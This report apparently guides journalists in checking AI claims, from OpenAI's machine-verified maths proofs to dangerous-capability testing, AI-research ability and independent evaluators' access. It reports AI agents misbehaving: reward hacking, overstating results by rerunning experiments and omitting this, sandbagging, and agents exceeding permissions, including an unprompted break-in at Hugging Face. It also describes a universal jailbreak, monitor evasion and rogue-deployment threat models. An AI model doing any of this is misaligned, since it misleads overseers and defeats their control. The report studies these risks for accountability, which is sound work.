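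OpenAI then published the argument with a Lean version. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that the published result was narrower than the announcement. OpenAI had proved statements C and D in the official description of the problem, which allow an outside force to push the fluid. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest, so it would never move without a force. The official rules accept a proof of C or D as a solution, but the proof leaves open whether a fluid can develop a singularity without an outside force. OpenAI said that it did not intend to claim the prize.

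The dispute over credit was harder to resolve because anyone can run a Lean proof, but it doesn't record where its ideas came from. To investigate that, a reporter needs dates, drafts and interviews. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on related problems with AI tools and published their own preprints with Lean proofs. Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof had circulated among mathematicians before the announcement, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone. It also noted that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

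### The Yang–Mills committee

The number of results also soon became a problem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical documents at once. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called this "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Ten days later OpenAI's repository listed 719 manuscripts after three withdrawals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). By then OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a research charity, had promised $15 million in money and resources for mathematicians who evaluate AI results. Few specialists could have read much of the material in ten days, so three withdrawals out of 722 is weak evidence of a low error rate.

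OpenAI tried another method for its next large results. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said that OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results.

One of those results concerned Yang–Mills theory. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down its basic equations in 1954, and physicists use a quantum version to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Nobody had proved that this quantum theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Proving this is half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and OpenAI's proof does not cover it. *Yang-Mills Exists*,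 a post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), explained the existence result to general readers.

Five experts agreed to examine the proof. Their chair, David Gross, shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the Lean proof's definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean proof agreed with the written argument.

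In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. If the committee had relied on the Lean check alone, it would have accepted a theorem that did not support the announcement.

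Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Few reporters could have found either problem themselves, because that required detailed knowledge of the field. A reporter could still ask the committee how the formal theorem differed from the announcement.

The committee's acceptance covers only this first submission, on pure Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI's October announcement also included quantum chromodynamics (the full theory of the strong force, with quarks) and "completions of the Standard Model" (the theory of all known particles). When the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material on 25 November, it marked every item as unassessed.

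The committee was also slow to let other people examine the proof. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, titled a critical blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. In *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, written for the French technology site Numerama, Lausson (2026) reported that mathematicians were pressing for publication and that a 1,147-page written version would have to wait. The Lean proof came out on 10 November with part of the material still missing, Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*. For the two weeks after the announcement, the public had to take the word of OpenAI and the committee.

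Douglas and colleagues defended the delay, arguing that a short, fixed hold lets reviewers publish a result together with an account of what it does and does not establish. Their own findings support that argument. But they conceded that a group should not set the rules it applies, and they decided not to hold back any more results until physicists had discussed the question openly. Without a hold, journalists will get results sooner but have to report on them before anyone has assessed them.

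### The Poincaré result, on its first day

On 4 December 2026, OpenAI released the next major result without a hold: six papers and a Lean proof that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. The conjecture states that any smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere is also the same as the sphere in a stricter sense.

Two spaces have the same topology if one can match their points one to one, continuously in both directions. They are smoothly the same if some matching is also smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrated the difference with the function *y* = *x*³. The function is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, is continuous without being smooth, because its graph is vertical at zero and has no finite slope there. One unsuitable matching doesn't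 prove that two spaces are smoothly different, because another might work. To disprove the conjecture, OpenAI's model had to construct a space that has no smooth matching with the ordinary sphere. Mathematicians rule out such matchings with an invariant, a quantity that must be equal for two spaces that are smoothly the same.

The computer did not check the argument in the lead paper, because the Lean proof uses a different invariant. The paper relies on Khovanov homology, a tool from the study of knots, while the Lean proof counts solutions of a set of equations known as nonabelian monopoles. GeekRadar specified that the Lean theorem establishes that the conjecture is false, which requires only one counterexample. The theorem does not establish other claims in the papers, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres (the mathematical term for the counterexamples).

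Kim Morrison, who now works on Lean, helped develop the mathematics behind the lead paper. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) pointed out that the Khovanov argument had no Lean proof yet and joked that it might be "nonsense". Morrison then opened a public project to write one and invited others to use their AI systems on it. If the project succeeds, a computer will have checked a second, independent proof.

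Early press reports disagreed about whether anyone had run the Lean proof. Faisal (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture* that the formal proof "was never actually run". According to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, OpenAI had said only that it had not run the Lean checks when it added the files to its public repository. A third party ran them almost immediately. 凤凰网's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) reported on 5 December that the proof had passed and that the other results still needed review. GeekRadar linked to the public record of the test, which showed that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms and skipped no steps.

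Other people were repeating the work. Go Check Yourself, a group that audits such claims for lay readers, recorded on 5 December in *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) that OpenAI's own files listed the review status as "unchecked". The group had saved an exact copy of the release and begun to inspect the formal statement, but had not yet run the proof. When a story changes by the hour, a reporter can avoid Faisal's error by writing who has run the proof and when, instead of calling it verified or unverified.

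### What a correct proof leaves unknown

Readers cannot tell from any of these proofs, or from the prime-gap proof, how much people helped. People may have chosen the problem, suggested a method or discarded bad drafts. Outsiders would need the full record of the work to find out, and so far they have mostly had the developer's summary.

The amount of computation is just as hard to verify, because nobody can confirm OpenAI's figures by reading the proof. OpenAI said that about 10,000 copies of its model worked on Navier–Stokes at the same time and reached the result in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years of continuous work for one copy. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to convert the argument into Lean and verify it. A customer with one copy of a weaker public model should not expect similar results.

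Successful proofs also don't show how often a model fails. A developer can try thousands of problems and publish only the ones its model solves. OpenAI's 719 manuscripts would look the same whether the model had tried 800 problems or 80,000. To estimate a success rate, someone outside the company has to choose the problems before the model sees them. A group of mathematicians did this in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten research problems that AI systems had a week to solve. Howlett (2026) reported mixed results in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Models have improved greatly since then, so those results no longer describe what AI can do, but the same design would work for a current model.

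A test of this kind again needs expert markers. OpenAI reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had tried all ten problems, and acknowledged that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". Lean can now do much of that marking when a model supplies a formal proof, but experts still have to write the ten formal statements correctly and confirm that nobody has already published the answers.

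## How are claims about dangerous or wide-ranging abilities tested?

To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers give it tasks and count the successes, much as on a benchmark. One genuine success refutes a claim that the model lacks an ability, but failures are harder to interpret because the model might have succeeded with more attempts.

Suppose a model succeeds once in every 200 attempts on average. Each attempt fails with probability 0.995, so the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. A tester would need about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At the usual 95% confidence level, 20 straight failures are compatible with any success rate up to about 14%.

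A success rate of 1 in 200 matters most when attempts are cheap and successes are easy to recognise. If each break-in attempt cost $10, each success would cost $2,000 on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to consider the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate.

This arithmetic assumes that attempts fail by chance. If they all fail for the same reason, such as a missing tool, 600 attempts reveal no more than 20 would. Much of elicitation is finding and removing such causes of failure.

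### Getting a model's best performance

A weak scaffold is a common reason that testers underestimate a model. OpenAI tested its model GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The model did better when the scaffold condensed earlier steps, which kept the relevant details available through a long attack. A tester whose scaffold lacked this feature would have underestimated the model.

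A small budget has the same effect. Testers often set the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI advises evaluators to report a score that is still rising as a lower bound.

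Active safeguards can also hide an ability, as the refusals in GPT-6 Astra's biology test did. Attacking the safeguards tests whether a criminal could get help from the product, which is a separate question from whether the model has the ability. The institute's experts found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a scaffold that reapplied the pattern at every step. A tester who tried only simple prompts could have missed how serious the weakness was.

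Testers have to check successes too, because models sometimes use a shortcut to earn credit without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting reward hacking as success.

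### OpenAI's advice and the evaluators' conditions

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI mainly advises evaluators to choose the scaffold according to the claim. They should use a tailored scaffold to show what a model can do, and usually a shared one to compare models. To test safeguards, OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. It also wants evaluators to disclose these choices in their reports and explain how they looked for reward hacking, refusals, contamination, faulty tasks and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

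Evaluators already follow much of this advice. METR, for example, keeps its tasks and scoring the same across the models it compares, and has re-tested models after changing its software. The advice partly conflicts with OpenAI's commercial interest, because stronger elicitation makes it harder for the company to rule out a danger. But OpenAI warns that a test of safeguards can overstate a problem if it gives the attacker too large a budget. The warning is reasonable, though a developer could use it to dismiss an unwelcome finding.

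Testers complain mostly about time and access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that they sometimes get days instead of weeks, often share a single connection with a usage cap, and are finding larger tests too expensive. A team in that position cannot raise its budget tenfold as the UK institute did. OpenAI wrote that it gives evaluators guidance on elicitation and access to the model's reasoning where they need it. The playbook does not commit the company to a minimum testing time or usage allowance, so an evaluator could follow all its advice on reporting and still test too little.

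Some safety claims also rest on evidence other than tests, which the playbook does not cover. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks from automated AI research and judged that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections did not depend on a new test of the model. It criticized the sample size, questions and framing of a survey Anthropic had cited about use of its model, and pointed to its own earlier finding that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

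### Can AI do AI research?

Developers regard a model's ability to improve its successors as both valuable and dangerous, because it could make progress too fast for people to control. The Decoder reported OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, on its own. Post-training is the stage after a model's initial training that shapes its skills and behaviour. A researcher told Sol to find the right settings, choose the processors, start the training script and verify that everything was running. The instructions suggest that the script already existed, so the episode is better evidence of engineering skill than of an ability to invent methods.

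To test invention directly, Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods at similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the rules of the task, Sol's share fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

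Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A developer that relied on such write-ups would have overestimated its models' research ability.

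By the time Epoch finished its write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the human paper. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Fable 5.1 fully solved the task. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without crediting it, and Epoch attributed the score mostly to memory. Epoch will therefore need a new paper for each generation of models if it wants to test whether they can invent a method themselves.

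The standard was also high, because a published method is a success picked from many human attempts. A human researcher with the same budget might have fallen short too. The low scores show that these models did not match a good recent paper, but they do not show how the models compare with a typical researcher.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human judgement to assess papers produced by an AI agent. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was designed to handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power to produce a paper. Researchers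 who had written the original papers then marked the results on a six-point scale. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, 9 expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' research judgement was much weaker. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, inconclusive tests. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Unlike the models in Epoch's test, they did not misrepresent their experiments. They gave up attractive claims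 when the data went against them.

The markers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Two questions is also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so the original scaffold is unlikely to explain those failures. The results describe only models from mid-2026. Owen and Bye judge that AI is far from automating AI research, but they add that progress has been exceptionally fast.

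METR's November update found a similar contrast. The title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful.

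Newsroom America also reported METR's finding that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what they had found most informative. The estimate does not conflict with the two rejected papers, because agents that take over the engineering could save researchers a lot of time while people still choose what to study.

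Epoch has tested an even broader claim, that AI can do a whole job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of the organisation's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%. AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller attempt. This test measures usefulness at one organisation better than an exam would, but an employer would still need somebody to find and fix the roughly one third that fell short.

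### What an evaluator needs to know

Tests like these need model engineers, because a technical fault can look like a lack of ability. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, had to fix a bug in their scaffold that affected Anthropic's models. The tests also need people with statistical training, who can tell an improvement from a lucky rerun like the one Fable 5 reported.

Only someone who knows the subject can judge much of the output. One of the rejected papers argued that no useful signal existed because a few signals had failed, and the human author who marked it recognised this as a huge leap. Biology and security also need expert judges, because instructions that persuade a layperson may not work. OpenAI has specialists try real tasks from their fields on its models and advise on the models' abilities and safeguards.

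Somebody also has to read the transcripts, which are very long when an agent works for days. Epoch discovered the repeated runs, and METR corrected its estimate for GPT-5.4, only because people looked at what the models had done.

Testing a claim that AI makes people more capable requires human participants. METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment matters because stronger researchers might otherwise choose the newer model. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measured the advantage of one model over another. To find out how much a model would help someone build a weapon, testers would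 need a comparison group without one.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, sets a higher standard. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. An evaluator that tests one ability can manage with fewer people, but anyone asked to vouch for a whole company has reason to heed Chiodo's standard.

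### METR's frontier risk report

In May 2026 METR published an assessment of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR examined the companies' most capable internal models and private information about how staff used them, mostly from February and March. In its *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, METR calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far.

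METR judged what the agents could do using six benchmarks, the companies' accounts of how they used the agents themselves, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

METR then considered whether agents would attempt harm. It collected incidents from public reports, the companies and its own tests, and put little weight on artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

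Finally, METR asked whether the companies would notice a hostile AI. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as one, and disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, whereas the most capable models could not reason at length without writing their reasoning down. METR judged that monitors reading the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

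METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR supported this second conclusion, that an ability is absent, with evidence about monitoring as well as failed tests. The conclusion is therefore stronger than if it rested on failed tests alone, but it depends on models continuing to reveal their plans in their reasoning. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second risk assessment exercise, from August to October 2026.

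### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can weaken a reassuring result, because the model may behave differently when it believes nobody is checking. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of this awareness. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. METR's conclusion in May depended partly on this kind of monitoring.

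Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by telling it that high scores might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third task. However, in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The figure was 0% in comparison samples without the threat. The high scores could therefore mean that GPT-5.5 does not sandbag, or that it recognised a test of sandbagging and behaved accordingly.

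Evaluators found this evidence by reading the model's reasoning, a method that is becoming less reliable. Transluce reported in August that models behave slightly differently depending on who they believe is asking. Its head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed this in their reasoning, but that in newer ones it is "no longer visible" and "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, also raised questions about the state of the science. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly recognise tests and cheat on them.

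Evaluators mostly accept the criticism but disagree about the remedy. Chiodo wants to sample a model's behaviour when it does not think anyone is looking. Steinhardt replied that random samples of ordinary use do not let evaluators anticipate new problems. METR's risk report used both difficult tasks and incidents collected from real work. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they were being evaluated, because hiding it from capable models is increasingly impractical and clear instructions help a model do its best. This approach is sensible when a model has reason to try hard, but it does not help evaluators find out whether a model would hold back.

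## What access do independent evaluators need?

How much access evaluators need depends on the claim. Anyone with an account can test what a product does, but checking a claim about how a company trained a model, or how its own staff use it, requires access to the company's internal information. Evaluators can see a model's raw reasoning, and most of the evidence behind a safety report, only if the developer shares it.

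### What each level of access lets an outsider check

The lowest level of access is the *public product*, which lets an outsider check the scores and features of the version customers get and attack its safeguards. The developer already sells this access, so it risks little except embarrassment. The tester may risk more, because deliberately breaking a safeguard can violate the terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop that called for legal safe harbours to protect outside evaluators who test in good faith.

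Access to a *pre-release model* lets an evaluator check launch claims by launch day and report a danger while the developer can still fix it. The developer risks having its plans leak or a late finding delay the launch. An evaluator also has to ask whether the model will change before release. For example, the version of o3 that customers got was not the one that produced the score OpenAI reported in December.

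To check a claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, an evaluator needs a *version without safeguards*, which answers requests that the product refuses. GPT-6 Astra's refusals left its true score on OpenAI's biological weapons test uncertain, which a version that never refused would have resolved. But anyone who stole such a version could use it to help with an attack, so the developer has to trust the evaluator's security as well as its judgement.

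Raw chains of thought help an evaluator find out how a model got its score, including whether it cheated or suspected it was being tested. A summary of the reasoning may leave out the sentence that shows this. Developers guard the raw text partly because a competitor could train its own model to imitate it. METR's public report on GPT-5 in 2025 left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of an "assurance checklist", and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected the conclusions.

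*Training and test records* show what the developer did, so an evaluator can check them for contamination, unreported runs, or training that rewarded cheating. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, wants outsiders to examine all of post-training, including intermediate versions of the model, its recorded attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received, and how the developer reacted to warning signs. These records also contain much of the information needed to build the model, so competitors would want them.

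Even a small amount of non-public material can help evaluators find mistakes. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research with access to some non-public material, and found that Anthropic's summary of a survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

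A deeper level of access is *permission to retrain or inspect the model*. If a little extra training brings out a dangerous skill, the developer's claim that the model lacks the skill is weak. Inspection means studying the model's internal calculations. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need this because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought. With this access, evaluators can alter the model's internal signals while it runs and see whether its behaviour changes, which is called steering. The developer's main risk is theft of the weights, the files that make up the model. A thief could run the model without paying and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting evaluators run experiments there.

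Some claims concern *internal-only models*, which a developer's staff use but customers cannot buy. Tests of a company's public products cannot show whether it can control the agents it uses internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. A developer that gives this access shows the evaluator how far its models have advanced and perhaps what it will sell next.

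Finally, *conversations with staff* help an evaluator learn how a company applies its written rules and which records to request. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low. METR (2025) followed up in writing and in conversation to get more evidence, and both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result. By allowing such conversations, the developer risks candid criticism and accidental disclosure. Spoken answers are also weaker evidence than records because employees can be honestly wrong about what AI does for them, as METR's objections to the survey illustrate.

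### Time

An evaluator with all this access can still have too little time to use it. Testing time has ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran out of time for part of its work on Astra.

METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, including its reasoning, for 10 business days before the model's release in September. It ran a small number of tests, including one in which the model does open-ended research and writes a report. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. It rightly called the result a preliminary assessment, because two weeks was enough time to weigh the company's evidence and add a few tests, but not to repeat 212 benchmarks with much care.

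More computing power does not fully make up for a short access period. A tester with a large enough usage allowance can run 600 attempts at once, but people still need days to design a task, find its faults and read the transcripts. METR later studied the pace of AI research at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

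Developers have a commercial reason to keep pre-release tests short, because every extra week can delay a launch. Evaluators can avoid this conflict by assessing each company as a whole on a regular schedule, instead of testing each model before its release. METR (2025) announced such a plan in November 2025.

### From short tests to AEF-1

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three weaknesses of this practice. A model may already have done harm inside the company before outsiders test it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. And a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual.

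An incident in July 2026 illustrates the first weakness. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, without being told to. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. That is a good argument for earlier access, but it does not show that an evaluator inside OpenAI would have noticed the problem in time.

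In December 2025, a coalition called the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. It is meant to ensure that evaluators are free of the developer's control, have enough access to answer the question, and tell readers the terms on which they worked. The coalition counts work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio, including METR's frontier risk report, as early adoption of the standard.

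The terms of METR's report were better than earlier ones, but the companies kept a good deal of control. The companies could not veto the public report, whereas some previous agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. But each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. A company could also leave the pilot before approving any of that information for publication, and readers would never have learned that it had taken part. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

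### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much closer arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. AI had begun to speed up its own development, he wrote, and the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents with similar motives could cause catastrophic damage.

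Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Without them, rivals would have to trust a company's promise to slow down. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

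Comparing embedded evaluators to bank supervisors is useful but incomplete. A bank supervisor works for a public authority that can compel the bank to cooperate, while an embedded evaluator from a non-profit needs an invitation from the AI company.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

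Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX welcomed the proposal within days, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also spoke in favour of embedded evaluators. Anthropic and other companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI has since begun pilots with Transluce and with Apollo.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei partly accepts the need for outside rules. In his first essay, he called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other leading companies. In November, he made this requirement one of five principles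 for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

### The open letter's five conditions

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what embedding would have to include. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce. They ask for at least five things:

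1. *Independence.* Developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses conflicts of interest.
2. *Several viewpoints.* Each developer should embed more than one organisation, with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the developer's staff.
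3. *Transparency.* Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter. Developers may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
4. *Protection from retaliation.* A developer should not sue evaluators over unflattering findings, and the evaluators should be confident that their funding will continue.
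5. *Access.* Evaluators should have what senior employees have when they do comparable risk assessments, including data, tools, offices and private conversations with staff. Data belonging to customers and other outsiders is an exception.

Protection from retaliation is probably the hardest thing for independent evaluators to secure. A contract can rule out a lawsuit, but a developer can still decline to invite an evaluator back without giving a reason. An evaluator with funding from other sources would survive that decision but lose its access.

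Some of the signatories run organisations that could win such placements, so they have an interest in the practice spreading. But they want embedding to complement greater public transparency and wider access for independent researchers.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received Anthropic equipment and desks and could use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

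METR is allowed to publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information that it set in advance, and it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them. These terms come close to what the signatories of the open letter asked for on access, but they are weaker on publication, because a list of categories restrains a company only if someone else can challenge how the company applies it.

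Two sets of reviews by METR show how redaction can work in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms, relying only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing.

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, drew on far more private material but had to leave far more of it out. METR could freely share its main conclusions, but not most of its best evidence. METR says the company's right to withhold material covered any non-public information, which is broader than the October terms. An earlier agreement may explain the difference, since METR started the work in August.

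Two cases do not establish a pattern, but the contrast makes sense because an evaluator that has seen training data and staffing figures knows many more secrets than one that has seen only a report. Closer access therefore lets the evaluator see more, but more of what it sees may have to be kept from the public. METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

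### Why developers hold things back

Anthropic said it made the November redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Trade secrets are a commercial concern, but here there is also a safety argument, since publishing how one company speeds up its research could help the others do the same. Outsiders would struggle to test this argument because the company making it also benefits from the secrecy.

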